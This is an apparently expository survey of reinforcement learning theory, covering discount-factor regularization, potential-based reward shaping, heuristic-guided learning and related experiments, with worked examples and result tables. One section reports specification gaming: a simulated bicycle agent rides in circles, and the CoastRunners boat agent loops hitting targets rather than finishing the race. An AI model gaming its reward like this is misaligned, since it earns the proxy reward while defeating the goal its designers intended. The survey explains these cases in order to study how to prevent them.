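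For example, an action that leads to five of ten states with equal probability has K = 0.8/0.1 = 8. The uniform distribution gets a weight of 80% after two observations and 7% after 100. An action whose outcome is certain, such as swimming left, has K = 0 and needs no correction, since a single observation reveals its effect.

The agent does not know the true probabilities, and the recorded frequencies are a poor substitute. When an action has been observed only once, its outcome looks certain, so the formula would remove the correction where there is the least data. Rathnam and colleagues instead sampled many sets of probabilities that were plausible given the data in their experiments and chose the ε with the lowest average error across them.

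In the small environments, this method had a lower loss than discount regularization and either came close to the best uniform prior or beat it. In the cancer simulator, its loss was close to the lowest that either of the other methods reached at any setting, and those methods had a much higher loss when their settings were badly chosen. The method also needs no tuning, which Rathnam and colleagues see as an advantage over cross-validation, because a designer who needs regularization often has too few observations to set any aside for validation.

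However, accurate transition probabilities do not guarantee a good policy. An agent in River Swim will still choose correctly if it greatly overestimates its chance of swimming right, but it may settle for the small reward on the left if it slightly underestimates that chance. The method also did worse than a single setting for all pairs when it was adapted for algorithms that learn values without a model of the environment.

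Results were better on a continuous version of River Swim, in which the agent's position is a number from 0 to 1. There, the separate corrections beat every fixed ε. But half of all upstream moves and a quarter of downstream moves took the agent to a uniformly random position, so the environment partly matched the method's assumption.

Giving each pair its own discount factor would not have the same effect. The proof of the theorem requires the bonus c to be the same everywhere, but c varies when ε varies between pairs. If rewards are never negative, a lower discount factor for a rarely tried action makes that action look worse, whereas the remedy makes its outcome look closer to average.

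### A penalty on large value estimates

Many algorithms never estimate transition probabilities. Amit and colleagues study temporal-difference learning, which estimates values directly from experience. When the agent moves from state s to s′ and receives the reward r, it adjusts its estimate V(s) a little towards r + ΓV(s′):

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + ΓV(s′) − V(s)].

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. The term in brackets is the temporal difference, the gap between the old estimate and one that accounts for the latest step.

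Amit and colleagues prove that lowering the discount factor from γ to Γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as keeping γ, multiplying the rewards by γ/Γ and the learning rate by Γ/γ, and adding a penalty of λV(s)² to the quantity the algorithm minimizes, with λ = (γ − Γ)/(2Γ). For γ = 0.99 and Γ = 0.9, the reward multiplier is 1.1 and λ is 0.05.

For example, suppose V(s) and V(s′) are both 10 and the reward is 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 1 + 9 = 10, so V(s) does not change. At 0.99, with the larger reward, the target is 1.1 + 9.9 = 11, which would raise V(s), but the penalty term 2λV(s) = 1 cancels the increase. Here 2λ is 0.1, which is also the number of imaginary observations per real one in the prior of Rathnam and colleagues.

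The penalty applies each time a state appears in the data, so states that appear often are penalized more often and states that never appear are not penalized at all. Amit and colleagues therefore predicted that a lower discount factor would help less with uneven data.

They compared it with L2 regularization, a standard method that penalizes the sum of the squared parameters. If the agent stores one value per state in a table and every state appears equally often, the two penalties are of the same kind. In a neural network they differ, because L2 regularization penalizes the connection weights rather than the network's value estimates.

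### When a lower discount factor helped

Amit and colleagues generated 1,000 random four-by-four grids and had the agent estimate the values of a random policy at γ = 0.99 from 50-step trajectories. When there were few trajectories, training with a lower discount factor reduced the error considerably, and L2 regularization did about as well.

They then kept the number of observations at 400 and varied how evenly these covered the states. As predicted, a lower discount factor helped most when coverage was even. But so did L2 regularization, which penalizes every state equally when values are stored in a table, however often each state appears in the data. The uneven penalty from a lower discount factor therefore cannot fully explain the effect of coverage.

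In another experiment, Amit and colleagues varied the mixing time, roughly the number of steps until the agent's position no longer depends on where it started. With two trajectories of 50 steps, both methods helped more when mixing was slow. They suggest that a short recording represents the whole environment less well when mixing is slow, so the estimates are noisier. In practice, slow mixing would also tend to make coverage uneven, which reduced the benefit in the previous experiment. They varied mixing time and coverage separately, so it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

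They also tested simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using TD3, an algorithm that trains some neural networks to estimate values and another to choose actions. The agent had at most 200,000 steps of experience. For each setting, they trained it from 20 random starting points and measured its undiscounted return over 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, discount factors of around 0.99 worked best, and with less experience lower discount factors generally did better. Even the customary 0.99 was lower than the discount factor of 1 implied by the undiscounted evaluation. Results varied widely between robots, and L2 regularization helped more than a lower discount factor in some cases and less in others.

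### Regularization and pessimism in offline learning

TD3 gathered its own data in those tests, whereas in offline reinforcement learning the agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try new actions. If it overestimates an action that the data hardly cover, no new experience will correct the mistake. Offline algorithms are therefore usually conservative. Some keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and others reduce the estimated value of unfamiliar actions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a lower discount factor can help in two ways, depending on the data and on whether the algorithm is already conservative.

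The regularization effect, as they call it, applies to a conservative algorithm when the data set is small or covers the environment badly. Like the bound of Jiang and colleagues, their bound on the loss has a horizon term and a sampling term, but their sampling term also includes a coverage coefficient. This coefficient is large if the optimal policy would often visit situations that are rare in the data. If the coefficient is four times as large, roughly four times as many observations are needed for the same bound, so poor coverage favours a lower Γ, as scarce data do.

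The pessimism effect applies when the data set is large and has good coverage, and the algorithm has no other conservative mechanism. Hu and colleagues consider every model that mixes the estimated transitions with random jumps of probability ε. They show that planning with a discount factor of (1 − ε)γ gives the policy with the highest worst-case return across these models. In the worst case, every jump leads to the least valuable state. The result also follows from the theorem of Rathnam and colleagues, because the jump's destination doesn't depend on the current state or action.

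But the theorem also holds if every jump leads to the most valuable state. An optimistic agent that expected such jumps would choose the same policy, so "pessimism" is a misleading name. Conservative algorithms also usually treat unfamiliar actions with more caution than familiar ones, while a single discount factor doesn't distinguish between them.

Hu and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and a suitable discount factor, the loss shrinks as the data set grows, even without another conservative mechanism. Their proof covers a variant of the algorithm that can lower the discount factor by different amounts for different state-action pairs, as long as the average reduction over the data stays within a limit. They call the differences between this variant and the simple method technical, but separate discount factors can penalize particular actions and a single one cannot, so the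 guarantee does not clearly extend to the simple method.

### Results on the D4RL benchmark

Hu and colleagues used D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data for testing offline algorithms. For three simulated robots, they combined 50 recordings of moderately skilled behaviour with up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. They trained three conservative algorithms, BCQ, TD3+BC and COMBO, with a discount factor of 0.99 and with a lower one, usually 0.95. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100, and each is an average of three training runs.

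| Robot | Algorithm | No random fragments, 0.99 | No random fragments, lower | 100 random fragments, 0.99 | 100 random fragments, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | BCQ | 59.6 | 51.5 | 18.6 | 52.1 |
| Walker2d | TD3+BC | 62.0 | 52.2 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Walker2d | COMBO | 26.1 | 65.5 | 13.3 | 70.7 |
| Hopper | BCQ | 52.8 | 40.3 | 1.0 | 41.6 |
| Hopper | TD3+BC | 52.5 | 51.0 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
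| Hopper | COMBO | 1.5 | 53.5 | 1.3 | 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 40.2 | 42.1 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| HalfCheetah | TD3+BC | 45.3 | 46.9 | 47.3 | 46.1 |
| HalfCheetah | COMBO | 32.6 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 29.3 |

Without the random fragments, the lower discount factor reduced BCQ's and TD3+BC's scores on Walker2d and Hopper by up to 12.5 points. With 100 fragments, their scores fell sharply at 0.99 but stayed above 40 at the lower discount factor. COMBO did badly at 0.99 on these two robots even without the fragments, perhaps because it also learns from simulated data, which Hu and colleagues describe as noisy. The discount factor made little difference on HalfCheetah.

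A likely cause of the collapses is that these algorithms build value estimates on other value estimates, so errors can accumulate. An error of 1 at every step can add up to 100 at a discount factor of 0.99, but only to 20 at 0.95. Scarce data alone cannot explain the collapses, because every data set contained the same 50 useful recordings.

These results seem to conflict with those of Amit and colleagues, who found that a lower discount factor helped less when coverage was uneven. But Amit and colleagues measured errors in a table of values, while Hu and colleagues measured the performance of neural networks that already had other protection against unfamiliar actions. The results are compatible with those of Rathnam and colleagues, who compared a lower discount factor with a better prior, because a lower discount factor can work less well than a better prior and still work much better than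 no correction.

Hu and colleagues also trained TD3+BC on 100 random recordings plus between zero and 1,000 useful ones. The best discount factor rose with the number of useful recordings. It also rose when they made the algorithm imitate the recorded behaviour more closely, which suggests that a lower discount factor and closer imitation partly replace each other as regularization.

A test of the pessimism effect used SAC-N, which trains several value networks together. On recordings of experts controlling a simulated robotic hand, lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the score from 3.6 to 97.1 for handling a pen and from 65.5 to 100.6 for hammering. For opening a door, lowering it to 0.9 raised the score from 2.2 to 106.4. The agent failed at a fourth task, moving an object, with or without a lower discount factor.

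These gains may not be due to the discount factor alone. SAC-N used 50 value networks for the robotic hand, and Hu and colleagues list such ensembles among the conservative methods. They also report that lowering the discount factor is a less effective form of pessimism than those used in the best offline algorithms, and attribute this to its uniform effect on all state-action pairs.

Hu and colleagues tested a shorter horizon on a simulated robot that has to find its way through a maze. The only reward comes at the end of a long route, which is where a short horizon should do the most harm. They compared only discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, or horizons of 50 and 100 steps. In the largest maze, the robot scored 45.7 with the shorter horizon and 37.8 with the longer one. In the two smaller mazes, the differences were within the variation between training runs.

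## The circling bicycle and potential-based reward shaping

The standard example of how reward shaping can go wrong is a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a bicycle upright and then to ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024). In the first experiments, the agent earned a reward for riding towards the goal but paid no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Randløv and Alstrøm remarked that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function". *Policy invariance under reward transformations* calls such failures "bugs" and traces them to the form of the shaping reward.

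Suppose the reward was proportional to the distance gained. On each lap, the bicycle gets 40 to 100 metres closer to the goal and then moves the same distance away again. The agent earns a reward for the first half of the lap and loses nothing on the second, so 10 to 25 laps earn as much as the whole ride to the goal.

Even so, circling at the start would not have been the best policy under this reward. A lap is about three times as long as the distance it gains toward the goal, so riding straight earns reward faster. Riding almost to the goal and circling there would have earned even more. The reward encouraged circling, but the agent had also not found the policy that would have earned the most.

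A boat in the video game CoastRunners behaved similarly. Players are supposed to finish a race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute this to badly designed shaping. However, OpenAI had used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race, whereas the bicycle's designers had added a misleading reward to a better one.

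### A bonus that is safe at one discount factor and harmful at another

A simple numerical example shows the problem. An agent in a straight corridor can step towards the goal or away from it. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal and nothing for a step away.

One step from the goal, the agent can finish and earn 10 + 1 = 11. It can also step back, step forward again, and repeat this for ever. Only the forward steps earn anything, so the return is

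γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²).

This comes to 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 49.7 at γ = 0.99. The two options have equal value when γ is about 0.956. The optimal policy walks to the goal if γ is lower than that. If γ is higher, it walks to the last cell before the goal and then steps back and forth forever, without earning any task reward.

In this corridor, training with a lower discount factor keeps the agent on the task. When policies are evaluated at 0.99, an agent trained with the bonus at 0.9 follows the best policy, while one trained with it at 0.99 follows a policy that has zero value. A bonus that is safe at one discount factor may therefore be unsafe at another.

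The designer could also make the bonus smaller, but the safe size depends on the discount factor too. With an arrival reward of 10, the bonus has to stay below about 0.21 at γ = 0.99 and below about 0.02 at γ = 0.999. A bonus that small may give the agent little guidance.

### The theorem

An obvious repair for the bicycle is to charge the agent for riding away as much as it earns for riding closer. Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem makes this idea exact. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

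F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this reward added if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds whether the potential is good or bad.

To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards along any sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. The shaped return then equals the task return minus Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does.

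Now let Q(s, a) be the expected task return after taking action a in state s and following some policy from then on, and let Q′(s, a) be the same quantity with shaping. The sum above gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays best. The equation holds for every policy, so shaping also preserves the ranking of all policies from a given start, and a policy whose value is 0.1 below the optimum stays 0.1 below it. For undiscounted tasks, where γ is 1, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further rewards, and that this state has a potential of zero.

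In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. At γ = 0.99, stepping back from the last cell now gives a reward of −0.98, and stepping forward again gives +1.01. For an agent starting one step from the goal, the table compares the return from finishing with the return from stepping back and forth forever.

| Reward | Finish | Back and forth, γ = 0.9 | Back and forth, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
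| Task reward only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plus 1 for each step towards the goal | 11 | 4.7 | 49.7 |
| Plus potential-based shaping | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The potential adds 1 to the return of both options at every discount factor, because the agent starts at a potential of −1. Like the simple bonus, it still gives a reward of about 1 for each step towards the goal.

Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, says the guarantee means that no cycle of states yields a net benefit from the shaping. This is not quite right for negative potentials. In the corridor, one step back and one step forward yield −0.98 + 0.99 × 1.01, or about 0.02. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, states more carefully that a policy cannot raise its shaped return by looping, because the shaping gives every policy from the same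 start the same total.

### What the converse claims

The theorem also has a converse. If a shaping reward depends only on the transition and is not potential-based, there is at least one environment, with its own transition probabilities and task rewards, where adding it makes the wrong policy optimal. The same shaping reward may be harmless in other environments.

The simple bonus in the corridor, for example, is not potential-based, but at γ = 0.9 it does no harm when the arrival reward is 10. If the arrival reward were 3, finishing would earn 4 and stepping back and forth would still earn 4.7, so the agent would learn to step back and forth instead of finishing. A designer who knows the environment well can check such cases, but without that knowledge, only the potential-based form is sure to be safe.

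Many algorithms give the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, which can change the optimal policy. For episodic tasks, Bahrpeyma describes a correction by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus before the episode ends, adjusting for discounting. The bonuses and subtractions then add up to zero, so the optimal policies stay the same. In small grid worlds, agents given uncorrected bonuses learned worse policies.

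### Choosing a potential

Since every potential preserves the optimal policies, a designer can choose one purely for its effect on learning. Ng, Harada and Russell suggest a potential that approximates the optimal value function, V. If Φ equaled V, each optimal action would have a shaped value of zero and every other action would have a negative value. An agent could then find the best action from the expected immediate shaped reward alone. A designer who knew V would not need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough estimate.

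In one of their tests, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, with a reward of -1 for each step. Its moves succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that each attempted move toward the goal would bring the agent about 0.8 cells closer, so they set the potential to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In another test, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with the number of flags it had collected. Both potentials use rough knowledge of the task and do not require solving it first.

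### The end of an episode

The proof relies on the term γᴺΦ(s_N) disappearing. In a task that ends after N steps, the term may remain, and the agent's actions can affect its value by changing where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how this can change the optimal policy.

In his example, an agent in a state with zero potential chooses between two final states. The first gives no task reward but has a potential of 1,000. The second gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent wrongly chooses the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

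Even with a single goal, a potential that looks harmless can have this effect. Suppose the corridor's designer subtracts 20 from every potential, including the goal's. At γ = 0.99, this adds 0.2 to the reward for every step. Stepping back and forth forever is now worth 21 and finishing only 11.2, so the agent never finishes.

The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whichever state the episode stops. In the shifted corridor, finishing is then worth 31, again 10 more than stepping back and forth. Setting the shaping reward for the last step to zero instead, as Grześ had earlier proposed, does not solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just before the end can mislead the agent in the same way.

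The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. The state where the episode stops needs a potential of zero in that episode, but it can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it.

### Different discount factors in shaping and training

The cancellation in the proof also requires the discount factor in the shaping term to be the one the agent trains with, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, point out. A designer who lowers the training discount factor to Γ but leaves γ in the shaping term gives the agent

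γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [ΓΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − Γ)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is correct shaping for Γ. The rest is a reward, given at every step, for being in a state with a high potential. It is a small amount of what *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* calls direct reward shaping, in which the agent receives the potential itself rather than the improvement in it.

The leftover can be large enough to change the agent's behavior. In the corridor, let the potential be 20 minus the distance to the goal, except at the goal itself, where it is zero, as Grześ requires. The last two cells before the goal then have potentials of 18 and 19. Suppose the shaping term uses a discount factor of 0.99 but the agent trains with 0.9. The leftover is 0.09 times the potential, so the agent receives 1.6 to 1.7 per step for staying near the goal. From the last cell, finishing is worth 10 − 19 = −9, while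 stepping back and forth forever is worth about −2.4, so the agent never finishes. If both discount factors were 0.9, stepping back and forth would be worth −19, and the agent would finish.

The same mistake would do no harm here if the potential were minus the distance to the goal, since the leftover would be a small penalty for being far away. A designer who writes the shaping term as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) makes the same mistake with γ = 1, which leaves a leftover of (1 − Γ)Φ(s′). An agent that stays in a state s forever collects a discounted total of Φ(s) from this leftover.

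Using Γ in both places preserves the policies that are optimal for Γ, but these may not be optimal for the evaluation discount factor. An agent trained with a discount factor of 0.9 still chooses a reward of 2 now over a reward of 10 in 20 steps, however high the potential along the way to the 10, because correct shaping subtracts the same amount from both returns. Some methods deliberately use different discount factors in the two places so that the potential accounts for rewards beyond a short horizon, which can reduce the data the agent needs.

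### Potentials as starting values

The theorem identifies the optimal policies but does not guarantee that an agent will find them. Wiewiora shows what a potential does to learning in Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. After moving from s to s′ with reward r, the agent updates its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

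where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′.

Consider two agents with the same sequence of experiences. Agent A receives potential-based shaping rewards. Agent B receives none, but its starting estimates are higher than A's by Φ(s). If B's estimates are still higher by Φ(s) at some later point, the term in brackets for B is

r + γ max [Q_A(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q_A(s, a) + Φ(s)]
= r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q_A(s′, a′) − Q_A(s, a).

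This equals the term in brackets for A, which includes the shaping reward. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, so the gap between their estimates stays at Φ(s). Because this gap is the same for every action in a state, the agents also behave alike, as long as they choose actions by comparing estimates rather than by their absolute size. Most common ways of choosing actions meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest estimate and taking a random action some of the time.

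A potential is thus equivalent to an initial guess at the values, which the agent corrects with experience. If the guess is too low, Wiewiora warns, the time an agent needs to reach a goal for the first time can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. Optimistic starting values avoid this in environments without randomness, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, so it tries others.

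Bahrpeyma cautions that this equivalence does not necessarily hold for neural networks, where updating one state's estimate also changes the estimates for others. He also cites experiments with neural networks in which adding the same constant to every potential improved learning. Under the theorem, this shift is irrelevant, but in Q-learning it is equivalent to raising or lowering all the starting values, which affects how the agent explores.

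Unlike the novelty bonus, which helped Sorg's bird by changing which behaviour earned the most reward, potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, even among those that a limited agent can represent. If it helps such an agent, it does so by making learning or planning easier.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want to improve a potential as the agent learns, for example by basing it on the agent's latest value estimates. Many researchers assumed that an agent could not settle on a policy until the potential had stopped changing. Devlin and Kudenko prove that this is unnecessary if the shaping reward uses each state's potential at the time of the visit:

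F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time the agent arrived in s and t′ the time it arrived in s′. The potential that the agent gains on arriving in a state is the same one it gives up on leaving, so the terms cancel as before and only −Φ(s₀, t₀) remains. They demonstrate this with potentials that keep changing at random throughout training.

If the potential changes during training, shaping is no longer equivalent to choosing different starting values, because those values cannot include later changes to the potential. A changing potential can therefore keep steering exploration as training continues.

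When several agents learn together, both fixed and changing potentials preserve the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach, and some equilibria are better than others.

Modern algorithms store past experiences and learn from them repeatedly, so the stored rewards can become outdated when the potential changes. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update them. If the algorithm updates only the potential of the state the agent arrived in and keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee is lost. If it recomputes both with the latest potential, each version of the stored data is a valid shaping problem. These problems all have the same optimal policies, but the theorem does not show that the agent's learning will converge as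 one problem replaces another.

### Potentials from vision-language models

It is hard to write a potential by hand for a robot that sees many objects. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input. They give it two images of the robot's surroundings and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. They train a neural network on many of these answers to score individual images, and use the score as the potential.

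The potential is zero at the end of an episode and otherwise lies between 0 and 0.9, which keeps it below the task reward of 1 for reaching the goal. When an episode ends at the goal, the agent loses the potential it had built up, so a potential above 1 would make the final step's reward negative. This would not change the optimal policies, but it could discourage an agent that has only just found the goal. After each round of new answers, the algorithm recomputes all the stored rewards with the latest potential, which is the second of the two ways that Bahrpeyma describes.

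The researchers tested the method on simulated robot arms that had to press a button, turn on a stove burner, flip a light switch, or open a window, drawer, door or microwave. They used small models, with 8 or 16 billion parameters, that were often wrong. Accuracy ranged from 48% for the drawer to 75% for the microwave. Always choosing the first image would have been right 49.5% of the time.

Even so, agents with this shaping learned faster on average than agents with only the task reward, in five training runs per task. The gain was slight for the door and the drawer, where the answers were no better than chance. On the button task, the shaping even outperformed a detailed reward written by human designers. The researchers also tried adding the scores directly to the task reward. This helped about as much as the potential-based shaping with the window and the microwave, but it interfered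 with learning on the button, the burner and the light switch, where mistakes in the scores could make the wrong behaviour optimal.

In another test, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model's answers on the door task with answers of a chosen accuracy and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level. Learning was clearly faster when at least 60% of the answers were right. When every answer was wrong, the potential rewarded the agents for moving away from the goal. These agents did worse than unshaped agents at first, but they still learned to open the door and eventually did better. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even misguided shaping may have made the agents explore more.

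## Combining shaping with a short horizon, then withdrawing both

Training with a short horizon gives distant rewards little or no weight, but shaping with a good potential can add information about them to the immediate reward. In the ideal case, the potential equals the optimal value function V, and an agent can act optimally by maximizing only the immediate shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s).

An agent might choose between a reward of 2 now and a reward of 10 in 20 steps, evaluated at γ = 0.99. The optimal value at the start is about 8.18. Taking the 2 ends the task and gives a shaped reward of 2 − 8.18 = −6.18. The first step towards the 10 gives 0.99 × 8.26 − 8.18, which is zero. An agent with a training discount factor of zero therefore waits for the 10. Without the shaping, it would need a discount factor above about 0.92 to wait.

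The shaping term uses the evaluation discount factor, while the agent trains with a lower one. In the corridor, this mismatch kept the agent from finishing because the potential was misleading. When the potential is accurate, the mismatch is useful because the shaping term gives the agent information about rewards beyond its training horizon.

### Heuristic-guided reinforcement learning

Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general method. The designer supplies a heuristic h(s), which is a guess at the optimal value of each state, and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains with a changed reward and a changed discount factor:

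- reward: r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
- discount factor: Γ = λγ

The agent's estimate of what an action is worth becomes r + γ[λV(s′) + (1 − λ)h(s′)], where V is now its own value estimate. It takes a share λ of the future value from its own experience and the rest from the heuristic h. At λ = 1 it trains on the original task, while at λ = 0 it looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. If h is zero everywhere, the method reduces to ordinary discount regularization, with the lower discount factor λγ.

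For γ = 0.99 and Γ = 0.9, λ is about 0.91 and the added reward is 0.09h(s′). This is the same extra term, (γ − Γ)Φ(s′), that mismatched shaping produced in the corridor. Cheng and colleagues show that their method and mismatched shaping differ only by correct potential-based shaping for Γ, so both have the same optimal policies. Their method has the practical advantage of keeping values in the original task's range.

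The heuristic does not have to be accurate. If h is only a fraction c of the true value in every state on the way to the 10, then waiting at Γ = 0.9 is worth 8.2c + 1.2(1 − c), a weighted average of its values at the two discount factors. This exceeds 2 when c is above about 0.11, so even a heuristic that underestimates every value by 85% leads to the right choice.

### Regret and bias

Cheng and colleagues divide the loss of a trained policy into regret and bias. Regret is the loss from solving the changed task imperfectly, which more data can reduce. Bias is the loss from training on a changed task at all. The division resembles the one between overfitting and asymptotic bias. Write V for values in the original task and W for values in the changed task, with an asterisk for the best policy and π for the trained one. Then

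regret = λ[W\*(start) − Wπ(start)] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [W\*(s) − Wπ(s)]

bias = [V\*(start) − W\*(start)] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ) × average of [h(s′) − W\*(s′)].

The averages cover the states that the trained policy visits in the original task, weighted by γ. They matter because a short-sighted agent's return from the start depends on only its first few actions. An algorithm that optimized only that return could learn a policy that chooses bad actions later, so the algorithm has to learn good actions in every state the agent will reach, as Q-learning and similar algorithms do.

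The bias is zero if h equals the optimal value function or differs from it by the same amount in every state. If h is within ε of the optimal value everywhere, the bias is at most ε(1 − Γ)²/(1 − γ)², which is 100ε for γ = 0.99 and Γ = 0.9. With rewards between 0 and 1, values range from 0 to 100, so no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore uninformative once ε reaches 1, which is 1% of that range.

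A more detailed bound separates the heuristic's underestimates, summed along the optimal path and discounted by Γ, from its overestimates, summed along the agent's own path and discounted by γ. An error of 1 at every step can add up to 10 at a discount factor of 0.9 and to 100 at 0.99. Overestimates, which are discounted less, can therefore do more harm, so Cheng and colleagues recommend pessimistic heuristics. Designers of search algorithms such as A\* usually want the opposite, a heuristic that never underestimates what the agent can achieve.

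Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic "improvable" if, in every state, some action satisfies

r + γ × average of h(s′) ≥ h(s).

With an improvable heuristic, the overestimates add nothing to the bias. The value function of any policy is improvable, but the potential that trapped the agent in the corridor is not. That potential was 19 in the last cell before the goal, while finishing from there gives 10 and stepping back gives 0.99 × 18, or about 17.8, both less than 19.

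### A wrong heuristic

An improvable heuristic is not necessarily a good one, as an example from Cheng and colleagues shows. An agent starts in the third of ten states in a row. A small reward lies nearby on the left, while the path to the right carries a penalty of 0.2 before it reaches a reward. At γ = 0.9, the optimal policy always goes right. Halving the discount factor without a heuristic produces a short-sighted policy that does much worse.

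The researchers then kept the halved discount factor and compared two heuristics. The first was the value function of an agent that moves at random. This agent earns less from the starting state than the short-sighted agent, but its values follow the same trend along the row as the optimal values, and the heuristic led to the optimal policy. The second was the value function of the short-sighted policy, which led to a wrong policy. With this heuristic, the agent would go right only if λ were larger.

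Both heuristics are value functions of policies, so both are improvable. The one that failed undervalued states that the short-sighted policy did not take advantage of. A heuristic built from the records of short-sighted agents may therefore make a new agent short-sighted too, even if the designer has checked that the heuristic is pessimistic.

Cheng and colleagues raise λ during training to protect against bad heuristics. This reduces the heuristic's influence and lengthens the horizon at the same time. When λ reaches 1, the agent is training on the original task.

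### Experiments with simulated robots

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots. Their base algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous control. In Reacher, the agent had to move the tip of an arm to a target and received a reward of −1 for every step until the tip got there. The heuristic was based on the distance to the target.

For the other four robots, the researchers first trained SAC and saved 50 policies from different stages of training. They recorded up to 10,000 steps from each policy, trained a neural network to predict the return from each state, and used its predictions as the heuristic. The guided agents also started by imitating the recorded actions, as did some of the comparison agents. Each result covers 30 training runs.

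Agents with the heuristic learned faster overall, although the gain was small for HalfCheetah and the Swimmer agents may have settled on a worse policy. Neither shaping nor a lower discount factor worked as well alone. Lowering the discount factor further without a heuristic did not improve on SAC with imitation. Using the heuristic only for potential-based shaping made SAC perform worse than it did with no shaping. Cheng and colleagues suggest this happened because shaping changed the scale of the rewards, to which SAC is sensitive, and because SAC was still solving the full long-horizon problem.

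The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the learning curves leave out the earlier training that produced the heuristic and the researchers tuned the method's two extra settings for each task. Agents that imitated the same records are a fairer comparison than plain SAC, and agents using the heuristic did better than them too.

The table gives the best settings the researchers found, with planning horizons calculated as 1/(1 − discount factor).

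| Task | γ | Initial λ | Full horizon | Initial training horizon | λ raised to 1 by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1.8 | No |
| Hopper | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | No |
| HalfCheetah | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 50 | No |
| Swimmer | 0.999 | 0.95 | 1,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Humanoid | 0.99 | 0.9 | 100 | 9 | Yes |

In three of the five tasks, the best setting never withdrew the heuristic, so the assurance that the agent ends up training on the original task does not apply to those runs. The researchers chose settings by the area under the learning curve, which depends on learning speed as well as final performance, and this criterion may have favoured a permanent bias. In another test, on Hopper, raising a constant λ above 0.98 reduced performance. Within that training budget, a permanent horizon of about 20 to 50 steps worked better than one closer to the full 1,000.

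They also tested the method on 16 video games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates a new level for each episode. They used the same settings for every game and raised λ from 0.99 to 1 during training. The method improved learning in half the games and made little difference in most of the others.

### How much data shaping can save

Heuristic-guided learning saves data by shortening the horizon. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) show in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that a guess at the value function can also save data by ruling out parts of the environment. They modify UCBVI, an algorithm that gives the agent an exploration bonus for actions it has rarely tried. They use the guess to scale the bonus and cap the agent's value estimates.

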